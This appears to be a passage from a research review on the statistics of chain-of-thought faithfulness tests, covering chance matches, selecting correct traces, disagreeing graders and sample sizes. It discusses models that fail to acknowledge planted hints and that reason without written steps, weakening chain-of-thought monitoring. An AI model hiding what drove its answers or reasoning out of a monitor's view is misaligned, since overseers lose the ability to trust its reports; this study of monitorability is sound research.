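When a model is forced to answer a multiple-choice question partway through its reasoning, a guess can match its final answer by luck. Such matches make the answer seem to settle earlier than it did, and later checks seem to have no effect. If the answer has settled in a share *s* of traces, and the model guesses evenly among four options in the others, the forced answer will match the final one in s + (1 − s)/4 of traces. A match rate of 70% then means that 60% of answers had settled, and a match rate of 40% means that only 20% had.

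On multiple-choice questions, a model's guesses tend towards plausible options, which are also more likely to become its final answer, so even the corrected figures may be too high. Chance matches are much less likely on problems with open answers, such as those on AIME. For both kinds of question, it helps to count an answer as settled only if the model also gives it at every later cut.

A cue that interrupts a calculation, as probably happened when the detector stopped Qwen3-8B too early, makes the removed text look more useful than it was.

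A model may also check its answer without writing anything. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models that pretraining has made better at predicting text are also better at reasoning without written steps. Edits to visible checks may therefore miss more of the checking in stronger models.

Some influences on a check never appear in the text. Macar and colleagues gave a distilled DeepSeek model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a professor's opinion. The model wrote "Wait" 30% less often in its reasoning when the hint was present. A test that edits the checks in a hinted trace cannot detect checks that the hint prevented.

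In one experiment, researchers took 40 reasoning traces that a model had written after seeing a hint, none of which mentioned the hint. They copied the opening sentences of each trace into a prompt without the hint and had the model continue. The share of continuations that ended in the hinted answer usually rose gradually as they copied more sentences, so deleting any single sentence would probably have had little effect. However, they had chosen traces that ended in the hinted answer. Traces that reached the same wrong answer without a hint might show a similar rise, and would make a good control.

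### Testing only the traces that ended in the right answer

Some experiments include only traces whose final answer was right, which can change the result even if every measurement is accurate. For example, if an experimenter edits 100 traces and 60 of them originally ended in the right answer, the result covers only those 60.

| Original answer | Responds properly to the edit | Does not | Total |
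|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Wrong | 16 | 24 | 40 |

The score is 48/60 = 80% on the correct traces and 64/100 = 64% on all of them. Pan and Pan give an exact formula for the gap. Let C be 1 if the original answer was right and 0 otherwise, and let A be 1 if the model responds properly to the edit and 0 otherwise. Then

gap = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1)

The covariance Cov(A, C) is the share of traces with both properties minus the product of the shares with each. Here it is 0.48 − 0.64 × 0.60 = 0.096. Dividing by 0.60 gives 0.16, which is the 16-point difference between 80% and 64%.

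The formula holds for any data, because the score on correct traces is P(A = 1 and C = 1) / P(C = 1), and subtracting P(A = 1) gives the right-hand side. The gap is zero if every answer is right or if the two properties are unrelated. It is negative if traces with wrong answers respond better to the edit, so selecting only correct traces can understate the score as well as inflate it.

Pan and Pan measured the gap on arithmetic problems made of linked whole-number operations. They replaced one intermediate value in each problem and used a program to calculate the new correct answer, so they could score the model's response to the edit even when it had got the original problem wrong.

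| Model | Problems | Original answer right | Proper response, all traces | Proper response, correct traces | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 1,000 | 51.5% | 50.7% | 58.1% | 7.4 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 300 | 48.3% | 52.7% | 58.6% | 6.0 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 200 | 66.5% | 55.5% | 57.9% | 2.4 points |
| GLM-5.2 | 100 | 79.0% | 44.0% | 45.6% | 1.6 points |

The gap for GLM-5.3 has a 95% confidence interval of 4.3 to 10.4 points. The two smallest gaps are compatible with zero. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores highest across all traces but third on correct traces, where the top three scores are within a point of each other.

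Difficulty explains part of the gap, since the problems a model gets right tend to be easier and it also handles edits to easy problems better. Pan and Pan measured difficulty by the number of operations. With one operation, GLM-5.3 got 75% of the original problems right and responded properly to 92% of the edits. With seven operations, it got 42% of the problems right and responded properly to 32% of the edits.

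Differences in the number of operations per problem accounted for 3.1 points of the 7.4-point gap (42.8%), and the other 4.2 remain unexplained. The number of operations is an imperfect measure of difficulty, because problems with 11 operations had more proper responses (55%) than those with seven. Grouping the same results by how far the edit moved the right answer accounted for only 26.6% of the gap.

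These figures do not transfer directly to tests of a model's own checks. Pan and Pan presented each edited problem as a separate task, so the model had to solve a slightly changed problem to respond properly. A model that can solve the original is more likely to solve the changed version. Editing a sentence in the model's own trace might produce a larger or smaller gap.

Selecting traces by their final answers can exaggerate the benefit of checking. In the earlier example of 1,000 traces, checks corrected 30 answers and spoiled 10, raising accuracy by 2 points. An experimenter who kept only the 820 traces with correct final answers would count all 30 corrections but none of the 10 spoiled answers, and would estimate the gain at 30/820, or 3.7 points.

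Pan and Pan recommend using all traces whenever the experimenter can determine the right response for each one, and otherwise stating which traces the score covers. They reviewed 18 papers and found that the practice can vary within a single paper. *Thought Anchors*, for example, used equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions for its main test on mathematics, but only correct traces for another analysis. They chose the papers deliberately, so the review cannot show how common the practice is.

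### Graders that disagree

The choice of grader can change a result even when the traces are identical. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) compared three graders, which gave overall scores of 74.4%, 69.7% and 82.6%. Pan and Pan cite the study for this point but quote only the first two scores.

The data were 10,276 cases in which one of 12 open-weight models had changed its answer to match a planted hint. Each grader decided whether the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint:

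- A set of 38 text patterns, covering phrases such as "the professor suggested", gave 74.4%.
- The same patterns, followed by a vote of three language models on the cases they missed, gave 82.6%.
- Claude Sonnet 4, which had to judge whether the hint was a reason for the answer, gave 69.7%.

Much of the disagreement between the patterns and Claude comes from traces in which a model mentions that a professor suggested B, does its own analysis, and arrives at B. The patterns label this an acknowledgement, but Claude may not, because the analysis seems to have produced the answer.

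For hints of this kind, the second grader found an acknowledgement in 97.3% of cases and Claude in 53.9%. In 883 cases the second grader found one and Claude did not, while the reverse happened in only two. The two graders agreed on 56.5% of cases, but chance would have produced about 54% agreement because the second grader found an acknowledgement in nearly every case.

The models' rankings also changed. The second grader ranked Qwen3.5-27B first of the 12 models for openness about its hints, while Claude ranked it seventh. The data don't show which ranking is right, because Young had no human labels. The cases come from Young's companion study, *Lie to Me* (2026), which uses Claude as its main grader and so reports the lower of the two rates for 10 of the 12 models.

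Whether a response acknowledges a hint is a vaguer question than whether it gives a particular answer, and graders do much better on precise questions. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one of the researchers judged whether 300 pieces of reasoning supported "yes" or "no". They agreed almost perfectly, scoring 0.994 on a scale where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means complete agreement.

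In tests on edited solutions, the measured rate of silently ignored errors ranged from 4% to 89% when only the instructions to the judge model changed. Comparing a final number with a known solution is therefore much safer than having a model judge whether a step "corrected" or "ignored" an error.

A grader that has the same error rates with and without the intervention usually shrinks the measured effect. If it accepts 95% of right answers and rejects 90% of wrong ones, the measured difference in accuracy is 0.95 + 0.90 − 1 = 0.85 times the true difference. If the intervention changes how the model writes its answers, the grader's error rates may differ between the two conditions, and the measured effect can be too large or too small. Experimenters can check for this by having people label a sample from each condition and by reporting results from at least two graders.

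### How many problems a test needs

In the example of 1,000 traces, the 2-point net gain came from the 4% in which the check changed whether the answer was right. A test that scores each problem with and without the check can use only that 4%, because the other pairs do not show which condition is better. With *d* as the share of pairs that differ and *g* as the net gain, the number of independent problems required is approximately

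(1.96 × √d + 0.84 × √(d − g²))² / g²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the gain if it exists.

| Net gain | Pairs that differ | Problems needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 4% | about 780 |
| 2 points | 10% | about 1,960 |
| 2 points | 15% | about 2,940 |
| 5 points | 10% | about 310 |
| 5 points | 15% | about 470 |

Branching from the same trace reduces the number of problems needed because it keeps the share of differing pairs low. Detecting a difference between accuracies of 80% and 82% on two unrelated sets of problems would take about 6,000 problems per set.

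The comparison of agents told to write more or fewer tests used separate runs on 500 tasks and found no significant difference. If the runs differed on 15% of tasks, detecting a 2-point gain reliably would have required almost six times as many tasks, so the result is weak evidence that the tests had no effect.

AIME has 30 problems a year, so 780 problems would take 26 years of the competition. Many experimenters sample each problem repeatedly instead, but 32 traces of one problem are not 32 independent tests. If a check helps on one attempt, it is more likely to help on the next. With *m* traces per problem and a correlation of ρ between the check's effects on them, the traces are worth approximately

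(number of traces) / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent problems. For 960 traces of 30 problems, a correlation of 0.1 gives the equivalent of about 234 problems, and a correlation of 0.5 gives about 58. More sampling cannot raise the total above 30/ρ. Repeated traces are still useful for measuring what a check does on those particular 30 problems. The limit applies to conclusions about other problems.

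Small experiments also exaggerate the effects they detect. In Pan and Pan's pilot run of 100 problems, the gap for GLM-5.2 was 1.6 points, and a test of that size had only a 6% chance of detecting such a gap, barely above the 5% false-alarm rate. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the pilot gap was 3.8 points, and Pan and Pan calculated that they needed about 1,800 problems to detect a gap that size. They ran 300 and found a gap of 6.0 points, which just reached significance (p = 0.046). If the true gap is near 3.8 points, a run of 300 could reach significance only by overestimating it.

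### The most and least exposed results

The results least open to these objections have large effects, a matched control and an answer that a program can score. The logic problem in which models received a working program but could not run it meets all three conditions. The second-stage test in ToxicBench is similarly clear. It used only 24 tasks, but the difference in results between true and false evidence was too large to be plausibly due to chance. Both results could still be specific to their tasks.

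Visual Evidence Gain is also well protected against chance, because it uses probabilities, and against the effect of merely making a call, because it uses sham crops. Its averages are less certain for other kinds of image because the main set has only 191 questions.

The finding that most reflections leave the answer unchanged is fairly safe for competition mathematics, because it involves no edit that could disturb the models. The size of the gain from reflection is less certain. Differences of a fraction of a point on AIME come from 30 problems a year, and the estimates depend on how well the extractor finds first answers.

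The True-Thinking Score is only partly protected against these problems. Zhao and colleagues read the probability of an answer instead of sampling it, which removes most of the chance variation, and their sufficiency test detects some redundant steps. But the score depends on forcing the model to answer and on randomly changing numbers, which can create sentences the model would not have written. For example, changing a 47 to 50 may be easier to spot than changing it to 46, which looks like a slip.

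The 0.005 threshold also needs to be checked against a placebo edit that rewords a sentence without changing its meaning. If such edits moved the score by 0.01, many of the steps above the threshold would have passed it only because the wording changed, and the true share of decorative steps would be higher than reported.

The accuracy gains from suppressing unneeded reflection could much more easily be due to chance, since several of them come from one to three extra correct answers. These experiments give stronger evidence that the interventions did little harm than that they helped, though they don't rule out a loss of a few points in accuracy.

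*Project Ariadne* is the most vulnerable to these problems because Khanzadeh planted a contradiction in each trace, which is an off-policy edit, and the paper describes no unedited or placebo condition. Readers therefore can't tell how similar two answers to the same question would have been without the contradiction.

The headline violation rate also rests on only 30 traces, which gives it a 95% confidence interval of roughly 59% to 88%.
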